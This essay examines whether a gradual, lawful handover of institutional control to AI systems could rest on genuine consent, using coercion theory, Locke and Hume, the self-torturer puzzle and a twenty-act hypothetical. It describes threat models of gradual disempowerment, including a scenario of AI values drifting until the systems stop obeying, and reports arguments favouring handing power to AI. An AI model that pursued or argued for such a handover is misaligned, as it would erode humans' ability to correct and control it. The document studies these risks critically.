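# Manufactured consent in AI handovers: persuasion, dependence and economic pressure

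## What is a peaceful AI handover, and why might it be peaceful only in name?

An AI handover is a transfer of final say over the economy, the state or other major institutions from humans to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays has only delegated a task, because a doctor can still overrule the software and the hospital can still switch it off. A handover has taken place once humans can no longer in practice reverse the systems' decisions, even if ministers, judges and company directors keep their titles and go on signing documents.

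Most writing on the loss of human control deals with AI systems that turn against their makers and abruptly seize power. A handover could also happen quietly, if governments and firms gave AI systems more and more authority because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, and voters, shareholders and customers went along with it. Such a handover is nominally peaceful, meaning that it happens without force and within the law. The term includes "nominally" because a transfer can meet both conditions even if the people who agreed to it were misinformed or had no real way to refuse.

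### Violent and voluntary disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued for a peaceful handover in a 2025 online reply to critics. He separated two ways humans might lose power. In violent disempowerment, AI systems take power by force, which he considers morally bad. In peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, as AI systems obtain legal rights, trade with people and are hired to run more and more of society. He thinks this will likely be morally good, or at least neutral, and hopes his own work will help to bring it about. He wants AI development to go faster because he thinks it would produce medical advances that could save billions of lives. Elsewhere, Barnett has predicted that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, and has called the prospect of AIs turning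 violent a "terrible tragedy".

Barnett had earlier drawn the line differently. In 2023 he sketched a scenario in which AI and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to producing nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and they give up real power while keeping their titles. At first the AI systems are content to work for people, but their values drift and they eventually stop obeying. Barnett called this outcome very bad, and noted that it required no deception and could happen even if developers had got the systems to do almost exactly what they intended. When critics later accused him of a reversal, he answered that he still largely agreed with the scenario but had used the word "disempowerment" carelessly. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he had made a similar complaint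 about other people's use of the word. He wrote that it does not distinguish a world in which humans receive less than 1% of global income but live well from one in which AI systems keep them poor and oppressed. He thinks the first world is acceptable and more or less the default.

How people live after an AI handover and whether they agreed to it are separate tests. People could live comfortably under an arrangement they never accepted, or freely accept one that later ruins them.

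The phrase "peaceful or voluntary" also treats two properties as one. A tenant who signs a bad lease because every landlord in town offers the same terms has faced no violence or lawbreaking, yet few people would call the signature wholly voluntary. Barnett concedes part of this. He has said that it is very hard to tell good-faith persuasion from propaganda when the subject is a speculative future, so he prefers to define the worrying kind of takeover by violence and illegality. This is reasonable if the aim is a line that people can easily see being crossed, since a coup is much easier to identify than a misled electorate. However, it means that every doubtful case is treated as acceptable by default.

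### Successionism

Barnett defends the permissibility of one kind of transfer. Successionism is the broader view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on what he calls the "worthy successor". In a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes the moral aim of advanced AI as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no single body speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things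 around will gain resources and power. Sigal Samuel, who attended one of Faggella's symposia for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), rejects the idea that one species could be more valuable than another from some cosmic vantage point. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

Both sides of this dispute give consent some weight. Sutton told Patel that people should want change to be voluntary rather than imposed. On the other side, Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for her own kind, similar to the preference for one's own family. But she would accept a very gradual transformation if each generation endorsed the next and no one was replaced at any particular moment.

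Sutton's wish is hard to reconcile with his four reasons. If they hold, succession will happen whether or not anyone agrees to it. People might sincerely welcome it, but their welcome would not cause it, and it is doubtful that anyone can give permission for something they had no power to prevent. Sutton could reply that only the fact of succession is fixed and that its manner is open, since he allows for better and worse outcomes. But then people would have much less choice than "voluntary" suggests.

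In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a more deliberate version. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could surpass humans in virtue, competence and decision-making speed, so humans should eventually give them most high-stakes choices. Developers should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and the systems should show skill at moral philosophy, stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work. Bentham's Bulldog compares the result to representative democracy, in which citizens already hand power to people they elect. One suggested route is to give AI systems political rights. If digital minds became numerous enough, they would then make nearly all decisions through ordinary liberal procedure, without anyone having to overthrow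 a government.

That is an attractive version of the peaceful handover, but Bentham's Bulldog also expects selection pressures to favour turning critical decisions over to AI in the long run, and thinks the only open question is probably which kind of handover occurs. The handover may therefore happen before the conditions meant to govern it are met.

### Why it matters that institutions need people

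What might push a society towards a handover that it had not chosen? Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the most systematic answer. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence through many small increases in reliance on AI, without a sudden seizure of power. They build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it.
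2. People keep the systems in line partly by deliberate action, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power can buy policy, for instance, and policy can then create more economic power.
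6. If they drift away from human interests together, humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the United States, payments to labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for roughly 70%. People have money to buy coffee mainly because someone needs their work. States also depend on people, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating this need as a main cause of more inclusive government, and they add that even a totalitarian state must find humans to staff its security services. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought. Culture has depended on people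 too. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but machines that can write, select and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going without them.

This can happen without any AI system plotting it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a competitor that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in government and the arts. They also expect firms that profit from automation to spend some of the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion, which would make political resistance harder as those firms grow richer.

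The figures on labour and spending are historical, and they describe economies in which people were always necessary. Nobody has observed a modern state or market that didn't depend on people, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it hard to see how much that dependence matters. Its conclusion is an inference about mechanisms, conditional on AI becoming a better substitute for human work across nearly the whole range of tasks. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view.

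Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but steadily lose their influence over what the economy is for. Their disagreement with Barnett is about the relative kind, which is very close to the world he finds acceptable. He expects AI to create so much abundance that providing for everyone will be easy. They regard the loss of influence as an enormous loss in itself, and they doubt that the comfort would last once people had no way to insist on it.

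They write about influence and do not offer a theory of consent. Their work bears on consent because a population's agreement shows little if its refusal would have changed nothing, and the process they describe could remove the power to refuse while leaving every election in place.

### Consent, pressure and manufacture

Consent is agreement that changes what others are allowed to do. For example, a surgeon's cut is assault unless the patient has agreed to it. Consent is valid when the person is competent, informed and free to refuse, and any of these conditions can fail without visible signs.

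Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a threat and about whether circumstances can coerce when no person does. Manipulation bypasses or misleads a person's judgement, as when a salesman invents a deadline to stop a customer from thinking. Leverage is the ability to harm others by withholding something they need, as workers can when a strike would stop production. Losing leverage is different from being coerced or manipulated, since a person without it may think clearly and face no threat, but the other side can then ignore their refusal.

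The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that citizens respond to pictures of the world that other people have largely composed for them, so leaders who control access to the facts can shape what the public accepts. The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) from him. They argued that American news media served powerful interests without needing a censor, because of their owners, their advertisers, their reliance on official sources, pressure from organised critics and the influence of anti-communism on their coverage.

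Manufactured consent has a wider sense in the debate over AI handovers. Here it means agreement shaped by those who benefit from it, or by a process that would have produced it whatever the merits. News coverage can shape agreement in this way, and so can dependence on a service or the loss of a job. If people would have agreed to a handover even if it had been a bad idea, their agreement is no evidence that it was a good one.

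Calling consent manufactured is a reason to look at how it came about, but the label alone does not make the consent invalid. Interested parties shape nearly all political agreement, and a trade union that campaigns for higher wages does nothing wrong.

### Twenty acts

An imaginary country has an elected parliament, a free press and independent courts. Over fifteen years the parliament passes twenty acts. The first allows the tax office to use AI to choose which returns to audit. The fifth lets AI systems decide welfare claims, with a right of appeal to an official. The tenth has them draft the national budget, which members then amend and vote on. The fourteenth lets them decide minor court cases unless either side asks for a judge. The seventeenth lets them fire air defences without an officer's approval, because attacks now arrive too fast to wait for it. The twentieth gives them the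 final say over the budget, courts and defence.

Every act passes by a proper majority after a public debate, and several general elections are held between the first act and the last. Nobody threatens a member of parliament or breaks a law. By Barnett's criteria this is a peaceful transfer. It also fits Bentham's Bulldog's prediction that even a slow handover will require discrete decisions, including at some point one to give AI systems control of the legal system. Parliament could have repealed any of the first nineteen acts, at least on paper. After the twentieth, repeal would need the cooperation of courts and armed forces that no longer answer to parliament.

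The members and their voters may have weighed the case and approved of it, but the votes could also have come about in at least four other ways. The most obvious is persuasion. The companies that sell the systems could run the campaigns for each act, and members could take their briefings from the systems whose powers they were about to extend. Lost leverage works later in the sequence. By the fifteenth act, the tax office has retired its inspectors and the courts have stopped training clerks, so a threat by either group to stop work would have no effect. Cultural change takes longer still. A voter who was five when the first act passed is twenty at the last one, has never known a person to decide a welfare claim, and may find the idea of a human judge a little alarming. The fourth is step-by-step delegation, in which each act looks like a small extension of the one before and no one ever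 votes on the whole change from the first act to the twentieth.

The routes can also combine. The same member might vote for one act because of a briefing and for the next because the human staff had already gone, and the parliamentary record would look the same whichever route led to the vote.

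## When do threats, pressure or deception cancel consent?

Whether the members' agreement was valid depends on how it came about. Philosophers have developed most of the tests for this using small cases, such as robberies, wage bargains and surgery, which are easier to judge than a decision about a state's future. The same reasoning applies to the larger case.

### Threats, offers and baselines

A robber tells a passer-by that he will shoot her unless she hands over her purse, and she does. In one sense she chose to, yet nobody thinks the robber may keep it. Most modern explanations of why start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a simplified version of his account, in which one person coerces another if he aims to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that if she does it he will bring about a consequence that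 makes it the worse option for her, and she holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

A threat cancels consent only if it produces the decision. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity. The robber behaved just as badly, but his threat did not produce her decision. Similarly, if a member of parliament receives a threat but votes for an act purely because she believes in it, the threat is a crime but does not cancel her consent.

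Threats are harder to tell from offers than the robbery suggests, because both attach a consequence to a choice. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that one could describe a bookseller who names a very high price for a first edition as threatening to withhold the book. The usual way to separate the two is to ask which outcome the person likes less, that of complying or that of refusing, and compare it with a starting point that philosophers call the baseline. If that outcome leaves her worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The passer-by would normally keep her purse and go home unharmed, so the robber is threatening her. A travel agent's customer who refuses to pay gets no holiday, but nobody normally gets a free holiday, so the agent is making an offer.

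Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of these words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He showed the difficulty with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens (the statistical baseline), but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave (the moral baseline), since nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines diverge, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should not then settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people would like all sorts of things, including free electricity, but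 a company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills is not coercing them.

Slow changes make the choice of baseline more important, because the statistical baseline moves as people get used to the change. Suppose software has decided every welfare claim for fifteen years with no appeal, and the welfare office then offers a hearing before a human official to claimants who give up their right to sue. This is a generous offer compared with what claimants have come to expect, but if the state owed them a hearing all along, the office is threatening to withhold something already theirs.

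### Wertheimer's test

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) argues for the moral baseline. Wertheimer studied how American courts, and the common-law tradition behind them, handle contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent, and drew from this a two-part test for coercion. First, the proposal must be wrongful, in that the person making it indicates that he will leave the other worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights. Second, it must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in.

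A threat cancels consent only if it is wrongful and leaves the victim no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener explains that a threat to break a man's windows unless he signs a contract is wrongful but may not cancel his consent, because he may have other ways to escape the threat or could claim compensation if the windows get broken. Whether giving in is reasonable also depends on what is demanded, since a man may damage a car to save his arm but may not kill someone to save his flower beds.

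When applied to politics, the wrongful-proposal part of Wertheimer's test is better worded as whether a proposal would leave people worse off than they "ought to be". *Payment in challenge studies* (2020), an article about paying volunteers in medical research, words it as worse off than they "would otherwise be". Read literally, this brings back the statistical baseline, and the slave owner no longer counts as coercing anyone. With "ought to be", the slave owner's proposal is correctly classed as coercion.

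If coercion depends on what people ought to have, nobody can say whether a handover was coerced without first deciding what citizens are owed. Barnett disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about this. Someone who thinks a state owes its people only a comfortable life will see nothing wrongful in a proposal that takes away their influence but not their income, while someone who thinks it also owes them a say will see a threat to take away a right. Kiener reports that critics call moral definitions of coercion circular for reasons like this.

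Some philosophers therefore try to define coercion without moral terms. Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) focuses on the coercer's power instead of the victim's options. On his view, a powerful agent coerces when it creates or exploits a large difference in power to constrain what others can do, as police forces and prisons do. Coercion can work through long-standing threats that alter broad patterns of behaviour, so there may be no single moment when anyone gives in. This helps in thinking about a body that controls courts and police, which may rarely need to threaten anyone in particular. But an officer who shouts "drop the gun" at an armed man also coerces him, and is right to do so. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moral definitions often admit that they need a further value judgement to say when coercion cancels consent. Wertheimer's test at least makes that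 moral judgement explicit.

Anderson and Nozick both treat coercion as something an agent does. A separate dispute concerns whether competition or poverty can coerce people when nobody makes a threat.

### Hard choices

A patient who will die unless a surgeon operates has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer and Miller (2014) argue in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers* that her consent is valid even though she has "no choice", because the surgeon is not proposing to violate her rights if she refuses. A rule that a lack of alternatives cancels consent would also hurt the people it was meant to protect, because patients who badly needed an operation could never authorise one.

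Other writers on medical ethics reason similarly about less sympathetic offers. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (2022) argues that people who join a clinical trial because they are desperate and have no other way to get care can still choose voluntarily. Prisoners are a harder case. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* (2018) cites William Green's argument that a sex offender who can shorten his sentence by accepting chemical castration is not free to choose, because losing one's liberty is so great a deprivation. Wertheimer and Miller do not find coercion a helpful way to assess that offer. Their position is easier to accept if the original sentence was just, since the offer then adds an option without taking one away. It would be much harder to accept if the state had lengthened sentences to make the offer attractive.

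David Zimmerman's island example shows why it matters how a hard choice arose. An employer offers a destitute man stranded on an island work that pays barely enough to live on. If the employer merely found him there, the offer improves his position, though the employer may be exploiting him by paying so little. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer itself coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is partly a dispute about words, because the coercion lies in the interference with the boats. Either way, the man's agreement is suspect, because the employer who benefits from it removed his alternative.

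Joan McGregor thinks a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and of its own power to influence whether something terrible happens to them. She thinks the origin of that dependence matters less.

Joel Feinberg describes a harder case for Wertheimer, in which a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill and, on most views, has no duty to pay, so by Wertheimer's test he does not coerce her. Feinberg says he does, because she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable. Feinberg's theory judges coercion by the pressure on a person's will, which also leads to odd results. Very tempting offers can count as coercive, and so can trivial threats to people with unusual fears.

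The surgeon and the millionaire both offer a rescue, but the surgeon asks permission for the treatment that will save the patient, whereas the millionaire's demand has nothing to do with treating the child. Kiener describes a version of the moral approach on which a proposal can be illegitimate if it ties a lawful act to an unrelated demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a crime unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. In a handover, an AI system that treats patients needs their medical records but not control of the courts. A company that offered cures to a state on condition that the state also gave up its judges would be much closer to the millionaire than to the surgeon.

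### Deception and missing information

Deception can cancel consent even without a threat, because the person does not know what she is agreeing to. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that her roof will collapse within a month unless she pays him to repair it. If this is true, she faces a hard choice and her consent is valid. If he invented the danger, he has deceived her. If he means that he will pull the roof down himself, he is threatening her. She might feel the same fear and sign the same contract in all three cases, so neither is enough to show whether she consented.

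Medical ethics and law offer the most developed account of how much a person has to know to consent. *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* distinguishes informed consent from simple consent. Informed consent requires the doctor to tell the patient about the likely side effects, the chance of success, the alternative treatments and what will probably happen if she refuses. According to LSU Law, the classic American statement of the legal standard is the 1972 case *Canterbury v. Spence*, which requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding, regardless of what other doctors usually disclose. The patient does not have to understand how the surgeon will do the operation.

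Not every omission defeats consent. LSU Law explains that a patient who sues must convince the jury that she would have refused the treatment if she had known about the risk. But it also says silence can be coercive when a doctor pushes a patient into a treatment by not mentioning an acceptable alternative, so that she believes she has no choice when he knows she does.

Large benefits are a separate worry. Christine Grady has argued that big payments to research volunteers can distort their judgement. *Compensation for cures* (2019) replies that deception and coercion undermine consent but money does not, provided volunteers understand the risks. If that is right, the great wealth that Barnett expects from AI would not by itself invalidate a population's consent to a handover. People would still have to understand the risks, though, and nobody has figures for a handover like the survival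 rates a surgeon can give a patient. People can consent to something untested if they know it is untested, as volunteers for a new drug do, but those volunteers can normally leave the trial. A reasonable voter would therefore want to know above all whether the country could reverse the decision if it went badly.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

These tests apply to one person agreeing to one thing. A state has millions of members, most of whom never agreed to anything in particular, so theorists of government had to explain how a people can consent.

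John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under political power. They must all agree to form a community, but after that a majority can decide for everyone. Locke thought unanimity was unworkable for daily government, because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and their opinions and interests conflict. On this view, a citizen who loses a vote has still consented indirectly, by joining a community that decides by majority.

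Most citizens never formally joined their country, and Locke held that parents could not promise on their children's behalf. He argued instead that people consent tacitly. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highway agrees to obey its laws. This obligation lasts only while they own the land or remain in the country, so a landowner who has given only tacit consent can sell the land and join another country. Only an express promise makes someone a permanent member. By the same reasoning, a person who files her taxes through an AI system has, at most, agreed to follow its rules while she uses it. Locke's theory gives no reason to treat that use as lasting consent to a handover.

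David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*. He argued that consent can be implied only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they owe obedience to their government because they were born under it. Most of them also can't realistically leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to go abroad. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. That man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board.

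He also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years with such well-disciplined troops that nobody rebels or even complains. The people hate him, and they celebrate when the old prince returns. Yet they obeyed both rulers alike, so their obedience cannot show that they consented to either. The best example of tacit consent Hume could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

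The man on the ship and the surgical patient both face death if they refuse, yet her consent is valid and his is not, for two reasons. She was asked and said yes, whereas someone has inferred his agreement from his not drowning himself. Also, the surgeon did not make her ill, but the man is at sea only because other people put him there. If a captain rescued a drowning swimmer who then promised to obey orders until they reached port, that promise would be much more like the patient's consent.

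A defender of AI handovers could also use Hume's argument. Hume pointed out that a majority of seven hundred people decided the English Revolution of 1688 for nearly ten million, even though admirers praised it as government by consent. He concluded that our duty to obey usually rests on society's need for government, and that consent has very seldom had much to do with it. A defender could say that if no existing state meets the standard of consent, it is unfair to demand it of an AI handover.

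This is a good argument against treating consent as the only source of legitimate authority, but it does less to justify the handover itself. Hume still called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists. His theory mainly explains why people should obey the government they already have, since disorder would follow if they didn't, and he thought violent innovations dangerous even when a legislature attempts them. A defender can reply that twenty small acts are hardly a violent innovation. But the defender would then have to show that AI government would serve people better than the government they have, and an argument about results cannot replace their permission.

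### Six questions for any handover

The tests reduce to a short checklist:

1. Who agreed, and did they have the authority to agree for everyone affected?
2. Did they know what they were agreeing to, including the alternatives, the likely result of refusing and whether they could undo it?
3. Did anyone get their agreement by threatening to leave them worse off than they had a right to be?
4. Did they have an acceptable alternative and, if not, who or what removed it?
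5. Would a refusal have changed the outcome?
6. Can people who no longer agree leave or reverse the arrangement at a cost they can bear?

A patient with no acceptable alternative to surgery can still give valid consent if nobody threatens her or hides anything from her. A threat usually cancels consent only when the person also has no acceptable alternative, while serious deception can cancel it without any threat.

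In the imaginary country of twenty acts, the first act lets the tax office use AI to choose which returns to audit. It does well on every question. Parliament has authority over the tax office, and the change is easy to explain. The tax inspectors are still there, so rejecting the act would leave them to choose the returns. A later parliament could also repeal the act.

Whether the members validly consented to the seventeenth act, on automatic air defences, depends mostly on the information they had. If attacks really arrive too fast for an officer to respond, the members are in the patient's position. The hostile state is wrong to attack, but that does not cancel the members' consent to the defence system, just as a gunman's crime does not cancel his victim's consent to surgery. If the supplier exaggerated the speed of the attacks, the members are in the position of the homeowner with the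 sound roof. They also needed to know about any slower system that would have kept an officer in charge of some decisions.

The twentieth act, which gives the systems the final say, is the most difficult. The members need to understand that they could not in practice repeal it, as they could the earlier acts. They also have few alternatives, because the state has lost its tax inspectors and no longer trains court clerks. If parliament's own earlier decisions allowed this to happen, it faces a hard choice, but its consent could still be valid. If the supplier lobbied to end the training of clerks so that parliament would have nobody else to turn to, it deliberately removed parliament's alternatives, as Zimmerman's employer did with the boats.

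Suppose the supplier says it will switch off the budget system unless the act passes. If its contract still has a year to run, it is threatening to break a promise, and the state has no staff left who could write a budget, so both parts of Wertheimer's test are met. If the contract has expired, the answer depends on the baseline. The state would be much worse off than it has come to expect after years of uninterrupted service, but the supplier may have no duty to continue. Under Wertheimer's test, this would then be coercion only if a company owes a government more than its contract requires once the government cannot run without it.

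Parliament could still reject the act. This would make an important difference because it would preserve the power to repeal the other nineteen, though it would not bring back the inspectors.

Once the act passes, the sixth question becomes the hardest to answer well. The voter who was a small child when the first act passed never promised to accept the arrangement. She uses the welfare system because no other office will pay her claim. If she objects, she would need another country to admit her before she could emigrate, and moving would gain her little if that country had passed the same acts.

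## Can people agree to every step of delegation without agreeing to the result?

The imaginary parliament passed its twenty acts one at a time, and the tests of consent are easiest to apply that way. Suppose every act passes them because the members understood what they were voting on, nobody threatened them, and they could have voted no. That would not show that the country agreed to the final arrangement. A man can want each of ten drinks without ever wanting to be drunk, and philosophers and economists have found more serious cases in which agreeing to each part does not amount to agreeing to the whole.

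### The self-torturer

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. According to the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, and the man cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he can compare all of them before returning to his current setting and deciding whether to move up by one. Each time he moves up, he receives a large sum of money, which Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman put at $100,000 in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, but he can never move down again.

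Each week the offer looks good, because he will be richer and feel no worse. But the highest settings are agony, and a man who accepted every offer would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that if he had to choose just once among all the settings, he would never pick the last. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he gives as examples eating, smoking and idleness, where one more bite, puff or lazy hour does no visible harm but a great many do.

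Nobody deceives or threatens the self-torturer, and he can refuse at any stage. If his preferences are reasonable, a person can have good reason both to accept every step and to reject the result.

A later post on Philosophy, et cetera (2016) denies that this is possible. If the whole series is a bad trade, it argues, then at least one step must be a bad trade too. The same point applies to the twenty acts. Let V₀ be the value of the country's situation before the first act and V₂₀ its value after the last. The total change is the sum of the changes made by each act:

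V₂₀ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₂₀ − V₁₉)

If the total is negative, at least one of the terms on the right must be negative. So a country that rightly regrets the whole series must have made a mistake in at least one act, even if nobody noticed at the time.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's whole pattern of choices is irrational, although no single step is a mistake when taken alone. They imagine Barry, who already has back pain as bad as one of the device's middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he cannot feel, and they think he should obviously take it. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Luke Elson argues that their case fails even for the self-torturer. The sorites is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never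 seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does.

The 2016 objection is stronger for a handover of control than for the self-torturer. An increase in pain that nobody can feel is arguably no increase, so the self-torturer can say that each step leaves him no worse off. But a state that gives up its power to overrule a court has lost something whether or not any citizen notices. So for one person with settled values, some step in the series was probably a bad trade, and the question is whether she knew enough to recognize it.

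A parliament, however, represents many people. Suppose a country with three regions of equal size passes three acts, each moving a public service to AI systems. Under each act, two regions gain a little and the third loses its local offices.

| | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second act | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Third act | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

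Each act passes by two regions to one, and every region ends up worse off than it started. This can happen even when all the voters are well informed and consistent. Each of them voted against one of the acts, so the parliament agreed to every step but no individual did. On Locke's theory, the losing region still consented indirectly to each vote it lost. But the community never voted on the three acts together, which all three regions would have rejected. The example depends on the regions judging each act by itself. If they had known that all three were coming, they could have agreed to reject them all.

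### Kahn's railway

People can also produce a result that none of them chose without holding a vote. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) discussed a railway that served Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all seasons and weather, so people used it only when they could not travel by car, bus or plane. Their fares did not cover its costs, and the line closed in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, but the railway had to decide whether to keep the line at all. Kahn concluded that when a hundred small purchases lead the market to a large outcome, the same buyers would not necessarily have voted for it.

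The commuters' dismay is weak evidence that they would have voted to keep the line, because they could express it without paying anything. They may have valued the train less than they said. But even travellers who valued it highly had no easy way to pay for a service they seldom used, because each would have preferred the others to pay. Kahn's argument requires only that their small choices may not have reflected what the line was worth to them.

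Delegation to AI could follow the same course without any act of parliament. Suppose a welfare office offers claimants a choice between an AI system that answers in a minute and an official who answers in three weeks. Nearly everyone chooses the system, and the office then closes the human service because so few use it. A claimant with an unusual case later finds that there is no official to see, although neither she nor the other claimants ever chose to close the human service.

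The educational site Living Economics summarises the remedy as offering people the full range of alternatives in one large bundle, which only a government can do. This works if someone can describe the bundle, but when the imaginary parliament passed its first act, on tax audits, nobody had drafted the other nineteen.

### Two calculations on the twenty acts

Suppose a country starts with 100 points of control over its institutions. Each act of delegation removes 2 points, and voters notice a loss only when a single act removes more than 5. After twenty acts, the country has lost 40 points and voters have noticed none of the losses.

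The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what voters compare each act with. If they compare it with the situation just before the vote, they never notice the loss. If they compare it with the situation before the first act, they notice at the third, when the total loss reaches 6 points. An election every five years would cover about seven acts and a loss of about 13 points. Voters would notice that too, provided the campaign dealt with the whole period and not just the latest act.

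The acts do not need to remove equal amounts of control. If the losses rise steadily, so that the last is twenty times the first and the total is still 40 points, the last act removes about 3.8 points and voters miss that one too. But if nineteen acts remove 1 point each and the last removes 21, voters will notice the last one and can refuse it. Adding up the points assumes that the losses do not overlap. If each act instead removes 2% of the remaining control, the total loss is about 33 points.

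Voters might have accepted the full 40-point loss in return for better hospitals and lower taxes if they had seen the total. But they never weighed it, so nobody can infer from their votes that they would have.

The second calculation concerns members who vote for an act partly because a later parliament can repeal it. Suppose each act has a 95% chance of being reversible in practice, and whether one can be reversed has no bearing on the others. The chance that all twenty are reversible is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and on average one of them would be irreversible. A member could therefore be right to feel confident that any particular act can be reversed, but wrong to feel confident that all twenty can.

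Independence is the weakest assumption here. A single cause, such as whether the supplier will return the state's data, might decide all twenty cases. The country would then have a 95% chance of being able to reverse everything and a 5% chance of being able to reverse nothing. Other kinds of dependence can lower the chance of reversing everything. If exactly one act were always stuck, but nobody could tell in advance which, each act would still have a 95% chance of being reversible, and the chance of reversing all of them would be zero.

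The chances may also fall as the series goes on, because the people who used to do the work leave or forget how. If the first act has a 99% chance of being reversible and the chance falls by one percentage point with each later act, the last has an 80% chance, and the chance of reversing all twenty drops to about 0.10. But not every act matters equally. A country that can take back its budget, courts and defence may not care much if it is stuck with automated tax audits. If only those three acts count, the chance of reversing them all is about 0.86.

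Tenenbaum and Raffman draw a distinction about smoking that closely matches the two calculations. Cigarettes might damage the lungs cumulatively, or each one might carry a small, independent chance of causing a harmful mutation. If the damage is cumulative, a smoker might work out when the next cigarette stops being worth it. If the risks are independent, the thousandth cigarette is as dangerous as the first, so there is no obvious place to stop. The standard theory of rational choice then seems to allow someone with stable preferences only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational.

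Stopping is even harder to justify by looking at the next step alone because each act lowers the chance that everything is reversible by less than the one before. The first act lowers it from 100% to 95%, and the twentieth from about 38% to about 36%. A member who cared only about keeping every act reversible would therefore object less to the last act than to the first.

### Christiano's account of a gradual loss

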